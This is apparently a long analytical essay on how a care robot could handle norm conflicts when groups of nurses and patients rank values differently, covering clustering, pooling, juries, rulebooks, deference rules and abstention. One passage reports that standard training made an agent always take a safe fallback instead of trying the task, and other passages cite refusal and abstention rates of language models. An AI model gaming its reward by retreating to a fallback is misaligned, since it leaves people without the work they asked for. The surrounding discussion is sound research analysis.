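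The shared meanings were also harder to learn than the overall scores suggest. In the car environment, the learned idea of comfort matched people's comparisons only about 75 per cent of the time, and such errors affect every group's model. If some real nurses do not count a muttered "leave me alone" as a refusal, an algorithm that assumes everyone shares one meaning may underestimate how much those nurses care about refusals.

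Different weights do not always produce different behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found cases where two clusters had different preferences but the machine acted the same way for both. A designer who wants to know whether a minority has gained anything should compare what the robot does under each model.

### Agreements with a limit on concession

Clustering puts people into groups whether or not they accept the group's position. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give each person a limit on how far she will move from her own position. The program links two people when the distance between their positions is less than both their limits. In each round, each person moves some way towards the people she is linked to, but is also pulled back towards her starting point. Links break when two positions drift too far apart, and new ones form when positions come close. Each group still connected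 at the end shares one agreement.

People give way least on what matters most to them. If person i gives value j the weight ωᵢⱼ and the agreement gives it ωⱼ, her loss on that value is

((ωⱼ − ωᵢⱼ) / (1 − ωᵢⱼ))².

A nurse who gives respect for refusals a weight of 0.8 loses 0.25 if the agreement is 0.1 away from her, while one who gives it 0.2 loses only about 0.016.

The published update rules do not guarantee that people stay within their limits, because they compare linked people's current positions and never check the final agreement against where each person started. Suppose five people stand at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on some scale, and each is willing to move at most 0.6. Neighbours are close enough to link, so all five can drift to 1, which moves the two at the ends by 1. Checking each final agreement against the members' original positions would fix this.

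Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the Dutch energy survey and to 36 countries in the European Values Study. The answers are real, but the surveys did not ask respondents how much they would concede. The researchers instead gave everyone the same limits, taken from the distances between pairs of respondents:

| Limit | Groups among 876 Dutch residents | Groups among 36 countries |
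|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

With the median limit, the Dutch groups wanted quite different policies. Turning the municipality into a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group's ranking and last in another's. The tightest limit produced one large group and many small ones, often of a single person. In the European data, the median limit separated a mostly Eastern European group, which included Italy and Portugal, from a mostly Western European one. The mostly Eastern group gave more weight to religiosity and the mostly Western group to permissiveness.

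People's positions were closer to their group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone. Some improvement is expected from grouping, since a method that put each person in a separate group would fit perfectly. The useful finding is that eight groups served the Dutch respondents nearly as well as 45. But the number of groups depends on the limits, and a designer who wants the limits to represent people's willingness to compromise has to ask people how much they would accept.

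### Pooling when a group is small

A model fitted to a few people will copy their slips along with their convictions. The usual remedy is partial pooling, which pulls a group's estimate towards the average for everybody:

estimate = n/(n + k) × group average + k/(n + k) × overall average,

where n is the number of people in the group. The constant k is the group size at which the two averages count equally. With k = 20, a group of 20 people is pulled halfway to the overall average, and a group of 80 only a fifth of the way.

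In the conflict on the stairs, all 20 nurses in the minority put refusals above safety, compared with 20 per cent of the hundred nurses overall. The pooled estimate for the 20 is therefore 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 per cent, so their model still ranks refusals first. If the minority had only 14 members, the same formula would give 49 per cent. Their model would then rank safety first and also follow the majority on the other three contested pairs, which would make it identical to the majority's model.

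So k should be estimated from the data. The standard choice is the variance of individual answers within groups divided by the variance between the groups' true averages. If every nurse slips on a fifth of her answers, the variance within groups is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the variance between them is about 0.058, so k is a little under 3. The answers of the 20 then get nearly 90 per cent of the weight in their own model. A k of 20 would suit groups that barely differ. Asking the same nurses again helps because steady answers reduce the variance within groups and justify a smaller k.

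### Whose model governs

Even with a model for each group, the robot still has to determine whose model to use for the patient on the stairs. The hundred demonstrators were nurses, and she was not among them.

| Deference rule | On the stairs | When her son asks about the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | The patient's ordering | The patient's, unless the illness also affects him |
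| The place or institution | The care home's ordering | The care home's ordering |
| The user's explicit choice | The ordering chosen by whoever set up the robot | The same, even if that was the son |
| A chosen panel | Whatever most of the panel favours | The same, perhaps with different members |

The moral case for deferring to the person affected is strongest when the robot is helping a patient on the stairs, because it is her body and mostly her risk. If she refuses help, the robot lets go if she puts refusals first and steadies her if she puts safety first, so no patient is subject to someone else's ranking. This protects patients who hold the minority ordering but not a nurse who holds it, since she may still see the robot steady a refusing patient who had asked in advance to be steadied.

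The rule depends on a narrow reading of "affected". If the patient breaks her hip, her son may have to give up work to look after her, and the home may have to find another carer. If everyone burdened at all counted as affected, she would never decide alone. A workable version gives her authority over what the robot does to her body and what it reveals about her, with exceptions only for serious harm to others.

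Deferring to the institution is simpler and more private. The home publishes its ordering, families read it before they choose, and the robot needs no information about anyone's moral views. But this helps a minority only if its members can gather in the same home. If five homes each have one minority resident in five and each adopts its majority's ordering, all five robots will follow the same ordering. And a frail patient can't easily move to a home that suits her better.

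A user's explicit choice respects autonomy only when the user is also the person affected. "User" can mean the patient, the relative who pays for the robot or the nurse who instructs it. If it means the nurse, the patient's treatment changes with the shift. If it means the relative, a son can choose a setting under which the robot tells him his mother's secrets.

### Letting a chosen panel decide

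*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) developed the best-known version of the panel. Its example is deciding whether an online comment is toxic, using a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people. A model learns to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. A website operator then specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw many times (a hundred in the evaluation) and takes the median of those averages.

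The panel's membership can change with the case. Half the seats might be permanent, while the other half go to women for a comment about harassment of women, or to Black annotators for one about racism. The system can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision, which shows an objector how much the decision depended on who was on the panel.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the pool of annotators, and the juries reversed 13.6 per cent of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common on comments that annotators disagreed about. The choice of jury therefore changes decisions, although the study does not show that the new decisions were better.

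For the care robot, a panel would bring back the majority problem on a smaller scale. A jury of twelve with seven members from one group would follow that group on all four contested pairs, and a jury split evenly would tie on all four. A panel drawn at random from the hundred nurses would almost never give the group of 80 a minority of the seats. Whoever allocates the seats therefore decides the outcome, and Gordon and colleagues concede that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors. They recommend publishing the panel's composition so that people can challenge it. They also warn that a company could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its own policy.

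Later systems mostly improve the technical methods. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports predictions at least as good as jury learning's, with about half the training time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, represents each juror by a few weights on shared scoring functions, so adding a juror takes little data. She cites work in which ten comparisons were enough. Jurors rank the possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. New jurors can replace old ones as a society's values change.

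Freedman's demonstration uses invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with weights she set by hand. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven cases out of nine, compared with one case out of three for juries that mixed centuries. This is only an illustration, but it fits the expectation that the more a panel disagrees, the more the result depends on how its votes are combined. A designer who appoints a mixed panel still has to choose between majority, proportional and maximin rules.

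Members of a real panel can also talk to each other. A nurse who hears that the patient has fallen twice this month may change her mind, but a predicted vote stays the same. Gordon and colleagues say that their system leaves out deliberation.

### A shared floor with local variation

Some norms have to be common to everybody, whichever model governs. Rulebooks offer a precise way to combine a common floor with local choices. Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook for self-driving cars that each region then refines, and they allow three kinds of change:

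- ranking two rules that the common rulebook left unranked;
- merging two rules of equal rank into one, for example as a weighted sum;
- adding a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each of these changes provably preserves every strict preference in the original. If the common rulebook ranks one outcome above another, every regional version does too. A region can only settle comparisons that the common rulebook leaves open.

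For the care robot, the natural floor is the two rankings that all hundred nurses share, S over T and C over R. Six complete orderings are compatible with it, including the 80 nurses' ordering, the 20 nurses' ordering, and the compromises between them. One home could adopt the majority's ordering and another the minority's, or the robot could use a different one for each patient, but the floor would prevent any home from letting the robot put answering the family above preventing injury.

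The restriction on new rules is severe, because a home that wanted a norm against waking patients at night could add it only at the bottom of the priority order, where every other rule would override it. Censi and colleagues accept this because a new rule placed higher might overturn preferences that the common rulebook had settled. A home with a local norm it considered important would have to get it into the common rulebook first.

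The norms in the floor also need to be chosen carefully, because they can settle the dispute without anyone noticing. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and regard almost every other priority as open to discussion. That is hard to object to in a car, but in a care home it would put S above C and R, which rules out the minority's ordering everywhere. A better floor splits S into two norms, one against injury to other people and one against injury to the patient herself. The first can go at the top for everyone, so that a patient's plan to poison her sister is never kept confidential. The second can stay unranked against her refusals, so that the deference rule still decides the stairs case.

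### A mother and son with different orderings

Deference rules are hardest to apply when two people are affected and belong to different groups. Suppose the patient's ordering is C, R, S, T, and her son's is S, T, C, R. He lives with her and changes her dressings. She has an infection that she wants to keep secret, and he asks the robot what is wrong with her.

The person-affected rule now applies to both of them, since the secret is hers and the health is his. The institution's ordering would give an answer, but the same one it would give for a son who visits at Christmas. Letting the user choose would make the answer depend on which of them had set up the robot. A panel with equal numbers from each group would tie.

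In this case the robot can tell the son to wear gloves and wash his hands when he changes the dressings, without naming the illness. It chooses which precautions to mention based on his interest in his own safety, and follows her ordering when deciding what to reveal about her. He doesn't get a full answer to his question, and he may guess something, but both of them keep what matters most in their own ordering.

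Now suppose the illness is hereditary. The son wants to have children and asks whether he should know about anything in the family. Any useful warning would reveal the secret. The floor does not clearly protect him, because he either already carries the gene or doesn't, so the robot's silence would not injure him as an infection would. But the information could change his decision about having children, which is one of the most important of his life.

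Asking each of them to imagine the positions reversed does not settle the conflict, because both can pass that test. The mother can consistently say that she would accept not being told if the secret were her son's, and the son can say that he would accept the disclosure of his own. The High Court in London faced a similar conflict in ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust (2020), where a man did not want his pregnant daughter to know that he had Huntington's disease. The judge held that his clinicians had a duty to balance her interest in being told against his interest in confidentiality, and found that they had not breached it.

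That kind of balance depends on how likely the harm is, how much the information would help and whether anyone could persuade the patient to tell him herself. Knowing which group each person belongs to doesn't determine any of this. Giving the mother's ordering priority because she is the patient would let it govern her son's life as well, and giving his priority would let his govern hers. If the home has no rule for such cases, the robot should leave the conflict unranked.

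### Inferring a person's group or asking her

A robot that uses group models has to find out which one fits the patient. It could guess from her age, religion or background, which takes no effort from her but risks stereotyping. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients in a religious community hold the minority ordering, compared with 15 per cent of other patients. Membership makes the minority ordering more likely, but the best guess about any one member is still the majority's ordering. If the figure were 60 per cent, the robot would apply the minority's ordering to the whole community and be wrong about two members in five.

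Gordon and colleagues measured how much such labels contribute. A model that made one prediction for everyone missed individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual records reduced it to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

Other evidence on demographic labels is mixed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy of treating a fact about a group as a fact about each member. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant association between annotators' backgrounds and their judgments. But *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of attributes explain a substantial part of the variation, on a dataset where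 an earlier team had found no benefit from single attributes.

If combinations do predict better, the intrusion gets worse, because the robot would need a more detailed profile. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) goes beyond demographics to what people reveal about their hobbies, jobs, belongings and relationships. A care home that collected all this to guess whether a patient wants help on the stairs would learn far more about her than it needed to. Keeping the data on separate devices might reduce the risk. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues list this as an advantage of their decentralised method, but they did not test the benefit, because every participant in their experiments could reach every other.

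Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group takes less work than fitting a separate model to each group, but it does not look promising. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that adding a demographic profile had little apparent effect on the judgments of instruction-tuned models, averaged across groups. It also cites earlier findings that demographic labels predict a person's judgments less well than that person's past answers or stated values. The members of a simulated panel may therefore have different demographic labels but make similar judgments.

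Even a group defined by its ordering has dissenters. Suppose three of the 20 nurses would put safety above refusals while agreeing with the other 17 about confidences. If one model is fitted to all 20, the 17 outvote the three, just as the 80 had outvoted the 20. In an extreme case, the European study treated each country as one participant, so an Italian who disagreed with the national average had no separate influence on the agreement. Splitting the groups further helps only until they become too small to fit reliably. Jury learning avoids part of the problem by modelling individuals, but a dissenter on the panel can still be outvoted.

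Asking the patient to state her own ordering deals with most of these difficulties. Five well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank four norms if she answers consistently, and the stairs would need only one question: "If you refuse my arm and I think you may fall, should I hold you anyway?" She does not have to reveal her religion or join a group. She can agree with the 20 about her secrets and with the 80 about the stairs, and she can change her mind.

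People can declare a false ordering, and they have more incentive to do so when others bear the consequences. A patient gains little by pretending to put refusals first, because she is the one who may fall. A driver who declares that speed outranks clearance arrives earlier but puts pedestrians at risk. A son who mistreats his mother might claim to value confidentiality highly so that the robot won't tell anyone about the mistreatment. The robot should therefore follow a declared ordering only when the main risk falls on the person who declared it, and the common floor should apply in all other cases.

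Declarations also have weaknesses. Some patients will not have thought about the question, and others will answer in front of a relative. Many will never answer, so the default will govern them. The home can use group models to show each patient how the robot would behave under two or three common orderings, and let her pick one, change part of it or ignore them all. The home's published ordering can serve as the default.

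A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to choose from any menu. If she declared an ordering while she was well, it should take priority over a profile of people who share her age and faith. If she did not, what she used to accept and refuse is better evidence than the profile, though her carers may disagree about how to interpret it.

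## Leaving contested conflicts unranked

Sometimes a patient can no longer say what she wants and her carers disagree about what her past choices meant, so no deference rule gives the robot an ordering to follow. The robot can then abstain from ranking the two norms and instead ask, hand over or take a default. A designer can build abstention into the priority structure by leaving out every ranking that some group rejects.

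### Keeping only shared priorities

The designer starts with one ordering from each recognised group, that is, each group whose ordering has passed the tests for error and for moral standing. The robot's structure ranks one norm above another only if all these orderings do. For the care robot, this keeps the two priorities all the nurses share, preventing injury over answering the family (S over T) and keeping confidences over respecting refusals (C over R), and leaves the four contested pairs unranked.

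Priorities that every group shares can't contradict one another. If every group ranks one norm above a second and the second above a third, every group also ranks the first above the third, so no cycle can form. Censi and colleagues prove that such a partial ranking also produces a consistent order on outcomes.

The two surviving priorities can settle some conflicts that involve both T and C, even though those two norms are unranked. Suppose the robot must either leave the son's question unanswered or give an answer that injures the patient and reveals her secret. The robot can still stay silent, because the answer would break S, which outranks T, and C also favors silence. If every norm is either kept or broken, there are 55 conflicts in which each option breaks some norm that the other keeps. The partial ranking settles 19 of them, and these are exactly the ones on which the 80 and the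 20 would choose alike.

A simpler rule keeps a priority if a large enough share of all demonstrators supports it. A threshold of 75 per cent protects nobody in the example. The contested pairs have 80 per cent support and the other two have 100, so the rule keeps all six of the majority's priorities. Raising the threshold does not help much, because real answers contain slips. If every nurse slips on a fifth of her answers, even S over T gets only about 80 per cent support, and a threshold of 85 per cent would unrank pairs on which everybody agrees.

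Pooled thresholds can also produce cycles. Suppose four equal groups rank the norms S-T-C-R, T-C-R-S, C-R-S-T and R-S-T-C. Exactly 75 per cent of people then put S above T, T above C, C above R, and R above S. Each person's ordering must reverse at least one of these four links, so they can't all have more than 75 per cent support. Any threshold above 75 per cent therefore prevents cycles among four norms. The level needed rises with the number of norms, and for the 19 driving objectives in ScenicRules it is nearly 95 per cent.

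A threshold protects the minority if the designer applies it within each group. If a fifth of the answers are slips, a group of 20 who all hold a priority would lose it only about one time in a hundred with a threshold of 60 per cent, but one time in five with a threshold of 75 per cent. The ranking of safety above refusals still fails the threshold, since only about a fifth of the minority's answers support it. Answers within a group can also cycle, so fitting an ordering to each group before comparing the groups is safer.

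### How a gap closes again

The Reasonable Crowd study tested driving rules against annotators' choices between simulated drives, and it shows how easily the majority's ordering can return when rules are left unranked. The experts who wrote its rulebook left a few pairs of rules unranked, such as keeping clear of vehicles on the right and on the left, so the rulebook could not compare 118 of the 1,682 pairs of drives, or 7 per cent. In most of these, the most important rules broken were the two on left and right clearance. In the rest, neither drive broke any rule.

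Helou and colleagues needed an answer for every pair so that they could compare the rulebook with other models. They therefore trained a decision tree, at most four levels deep, on the annotators' pooled labels and used it wherever the rulebook gave no answer. This let the majority of annotators decide the pairs that the experts had left open. The rulebook and tree together matched the labels on 78.4 per cent of all pairs. The rulebook alone matched them on 78.9 per cent of the pairs it could compare, so the tree must have matched roughly 72 per cent of the rest.

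This was harmless, since the experts had left the gaps because they were indifferent, and whether a car passes closer on the left is not a matter of conscience. In a care robot, the same step would defeat the purpose, because a tree trained on the hundred nurses' answers would restore the majority's ranking on all four contested pairs. Planning software that requires a complete order, like nuTonomy's, also creates pressure to rank contested pairs, because somebody has to fill every gap before the machine can run. To keep a gap, a designer has to mark it as deliberate and specify what the machine does when it reaches it.

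### Disagreement and the model's uncertainty

Engineers usually make a model abstain when it is uncertain, which is a different matter from people disagreeing. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of such systems, measure a model's uncertainty by its Shannon entropy,

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to one of two answers. The result is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when it considers both answers equally likely.

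Disagreement between groups needs its own measure. A simple one takes the share of each group that ranks one norm above the other, and subtracts the lowest share from the highest. This gap is 0 if the groups agree and 1 if they are completely opposed. On the stairs, the two measures can come apart:

| Nurses' answers about the stairs | Entropy of a pooled model | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
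| 80 would steady the patient, 20 would let her go | 0.72 | 1 |
| All would steady her, but each slips on a fifth of her answers | 0.72 | 0 |
| 98 would steady her, 2 would let her go | 0.14 | 1 |
| Nobody has answered | 1 | Unknown |

A robot that abstains when the entropy of the answers exceeds 0.9 bits would act without asking in every case but the last, because entropy is that high only when the answers split more evenly than about 68 to 32. It would be most confident when overriding the smallest minority. Collecting more answers can reduce a model's uncertainty about what each group thinks, but it can't resolve a real disagreement between groups.

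A model's uncertainty is only a rough stand-in for disagreement between people, even when the two are related. In the Reasonable Crowd study, the best model's confidence accounted for about half of the variation in the annotators' agreement.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains on the rest. The idea dates to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. In learning to defer, the model instead hands a case to a human when that person is more likely to be right than the model is.

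Both methods assume there is a right answer. If the designer takes it from the pooled fit, the 20 nurses count as wrong on every contested pair, and a system that learns whom to ask about the stairs will learn not to ask the nurses.

Abstaining on low confidence can also widen existing inequalities. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but the worst-served groups gained less or lost accuracy. On one language task, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst. When a model judged hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model answered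 fewer cases.

This happened because the models had learned shortcuts that made them confidently wrong about certain groups. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients whose fluid hasn't been treated yet. Abstention removes only low-confidence mistakes. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention helped all the groups, but that training required group labels. The figures do not apply to norm orderings, because these tasks had right answers and the groups had nothing to do with moral views. The mechanism probably does apply, because a model fitted to all hundred nurses would be confidently wrong about what the 20 think.

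People whose cases a model refers to a human also go through a different procedure. Sargeant and colleagues give a hypothetical example from consumer credit, in which applicants from groups with incomplete records would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. They argue that this risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. In a care home, a patient whose wishes are contested could likewise wait longer for help than one whose wishes nobody disputes.

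Training a machine to abstain at the right times is harder than it looks. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and some value c in between for a safe fallback, such as admitting ignorance or handing the task over. In a maze test with c set to 0.4, two standard training methods soon produced an agent that always took the fallback. Their alternative maximises

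(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)),

which keeps pushing the model towards success even when it has nearly stopped trying. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious version cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lost only 3.1 points of success.

With these rewards, an attempt is better on average than falling back when its chance of success exceeds c. If success on the stairs means agreeing with a randomly chosen nurse, steadying the patient succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the robot should fall back only if c is above 0.8. A designer could instead count an action as a success only if every recognised group accepts it. No action on the stairs would qualify, so falling back would be best at any value of c. Telling a son to wear gloves without naming his mother's infection might qualify, and the robot would have a reason to look for such options before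 falling back.

### Language models and moral indecision

Current language models seldom abstain on moral questions unless trained or prompted to. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of two patients should receive a kidney and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin across most cases, but the models rarely did. Other wordings of the option, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

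They also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the models often flipped the coin, but more than 60 per cent of these indecisive answers came where the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had been undecided.

A robot could get a perfect score on this test without learning when groups disagree. The coin records one person's hesitation, but the 80 nurses and the other 20 may all be sure of their answers about the stairs.

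*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including a set of moral dilemmas. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint remained difficult. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the versions without it. A carefully written instruction helped models abstain, which suggests that designers can correct some of the failure to abstain. However, the models are now old, and the result covers many kinds of unanswerable question besides moral ones.

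More recent models show a similar pattern. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) put dilemmas directly to nine models, and seven of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, refused or gave an unusable answer at most 0.2 per cent of the time. The highest rate was 17 per cent, for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. But the test asked for one of two options, so these figures measure how often models refuse a forced choice, not what they would do if they could abstain. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) likewise told models to call conduct either acceptable or unacceptable.

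*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) discusses whether a model facing a deep conflict of values should refuse, present several perspectives or let the user set its priorities beforehand. Presenting several perspectives can be a complete answer for a chatbot, but a robot beside a patient on the stairs still has to either move its arm or keep it still.

### What the robot does instead

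Whatever the robot does after it abstains will favour one of the groups. Doing nothing seems the most neutral course, but in the care robot example it gives the 20 everything they want:

| Conflict | If the robot does nothing | If it takes the act that is easier to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The hoarded pills | It keeps the secret, as the 20 want | Unclear, since disclosure and an overdose can both be permanent |
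| The stairs | It lets her walk alone, as the 20 want | It steadies her, as the 80 want |
| The diagnosis | It keeps the secret, as the 20 want | It stays silent for now, as the 20 want |
| The blood pressure | It takes no reading, as the 20 want | It waits, as the 20 want |

This is because C and R only forbid actions, so a passive robot always follows them, whereas S and T sometimes require action. A robot that stays silent about the diagnosis keeps the confidence whether or not it ranks confidences above truthful answers. With this default, the 20 win all four contested conflicts, compared with two under maximin.

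"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. If the robot is already holding the patient's arm when she refuses help, doing nothing means continuing to hold her. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this ambiguity to test language models. In one of its 218 scenarios, a driver has injured a deer. In one version, the question is whether the driver should tell a friend to kill it to end its suffering. In the other, it is whether the driver should stop a friend who is about to do so. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so the outcome depends on the starting situation.

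The eight models in the main test answered this way in 6 to 55 per cent of the scenarios, averaging 30 per cent. Lee and colleagues had selected these scenarios from a larger set because a language model gave conflicting verdicts on them when it played a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher. In a random sample of the larger set, the average was about 17 per cent. Conflict between simulated philosophers is only a rough substitute for disagreement among people, and the instructions forbade abstaining. Even so, the results suggest that a designer cannot rely on a model to treat a contested case evenly just because the model leans towards inaction.

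Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average to 14 per cent, and asking them to state a moral principle first lowered it to 21 per cent. Both methods also made models more likely to make the opposite mistake of intervening in both versions. Asking them to imagine the reversed case raised the average to 57 per cent. A designer could run the same test on the care robot by starting the stairs case both with and without the robot's hand on the patient's arm.

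Choosing the more reversible act has a better rationale, because it leaves room for a later correction. Sometimes the norms themselves determine which act is more reversible. Staying silent today doesn't yet break the norm about truthful answers, but a single disclosure permanently breaks the norm on confidences. In the stairs case, the formulas don't identify the more reversible act, because a moment of injury and a moment of forced help each break a norm permanently. The designer has to judge that a broken hip is harder to undo than a hand on the arm, and the patient may disagree.

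Asking the patient respects her claim to decide what happens to her, but doing so can give away the secret. If the robot says "I need to check with your mother" only when she has something to hide, her son learns that she is hiding something. To avoid this, the robot would have to give the same reply to every question about her health, including harmless ones.

When the robot hands a decision over to a human, the outcome depends on who answers the call. If it calls one of the hundred nurses at random, the view of the 80 prevails four times out of five. This is much like what patients already face, since their treatment depends on which nurse is on shift. If the robot calls three nurses and follows the majority, the view of the 80 prevails about nine times out of ten.

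A fixed default is faster and lets families know what to expect. But it also ranks the pair in practice, so the home needs to justify it as openly as any other priority. If the default is whatever most nurses prefer, leaving the pair unranked delays the decision without protecting anyone.

### Delay, workload and vetoes

Some conflicts leave no time for abstention. A patient can fall in a second, and a nurse may need a minute to arrive. Censi and colleagues allow no category of infeasible outcomes, because a car has to choose the least catastrophic option even if every option is catastrophic. The people involved have to settle such conflicts beforehand, for instance when a patient moves into the home.

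Handovers also take staff time. If a home has 60 patients, each patient meets one contested conflict a day, and a nurse spends five minutes on each conflict, the work takes five hours a day, much of it on questions that recur. The robot can save most of this time by recording a patient's answer and asking again only if she objects or her condition changes. Without this record, busy nurses may start approving whatever the robot suggests.

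Every recognised group can veto any priority, so each added group can leave more conflicts unranked. If groups' orderings were random, two groups would agree on half of all pairs on average, but five would agree on only one in sixteen. A single group whose ordering reverses the majority's would leave the care robot with no priorities at all. The robot would then have to ask before refusing to tell an angry relative where to find the person he wants to attack. A common floor that protects other people from injury prevents this, provided that no group can veto the floor.

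The veto also helps some groups more than others. With inaction as the default, the 20 get their way by objecting, so they have little reason to accept a compromise such as steadying only patients who have fallen before. If the default were to steady patients and answer families, the 80 would have little reason to compromise. A temporary default with a review date would give both groups more reason to negotiate, although the group it favours could still gain by stalling.

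If the nurses who take the handovers share the majority's view, handing over may delay the decision without changing it. Sargeant and colleagues discuss always showing people a model's uncertain predictions with a warning flag, instead of withholding them. They consider this legally safer but leave open whether it improves decisions, since people often follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. For a contested conflict, one flagged recommendation from a pooled model would still show the nurse the majority's answer. The robot could instead show what each group's ordering recommends and ask her to record a reason for her choice. The home could then check the records for each contested pair. If nurses have settled the stairs case the majority's way every time, the majority's ranking still applies in practice, even though the software leaves the pair unranked.
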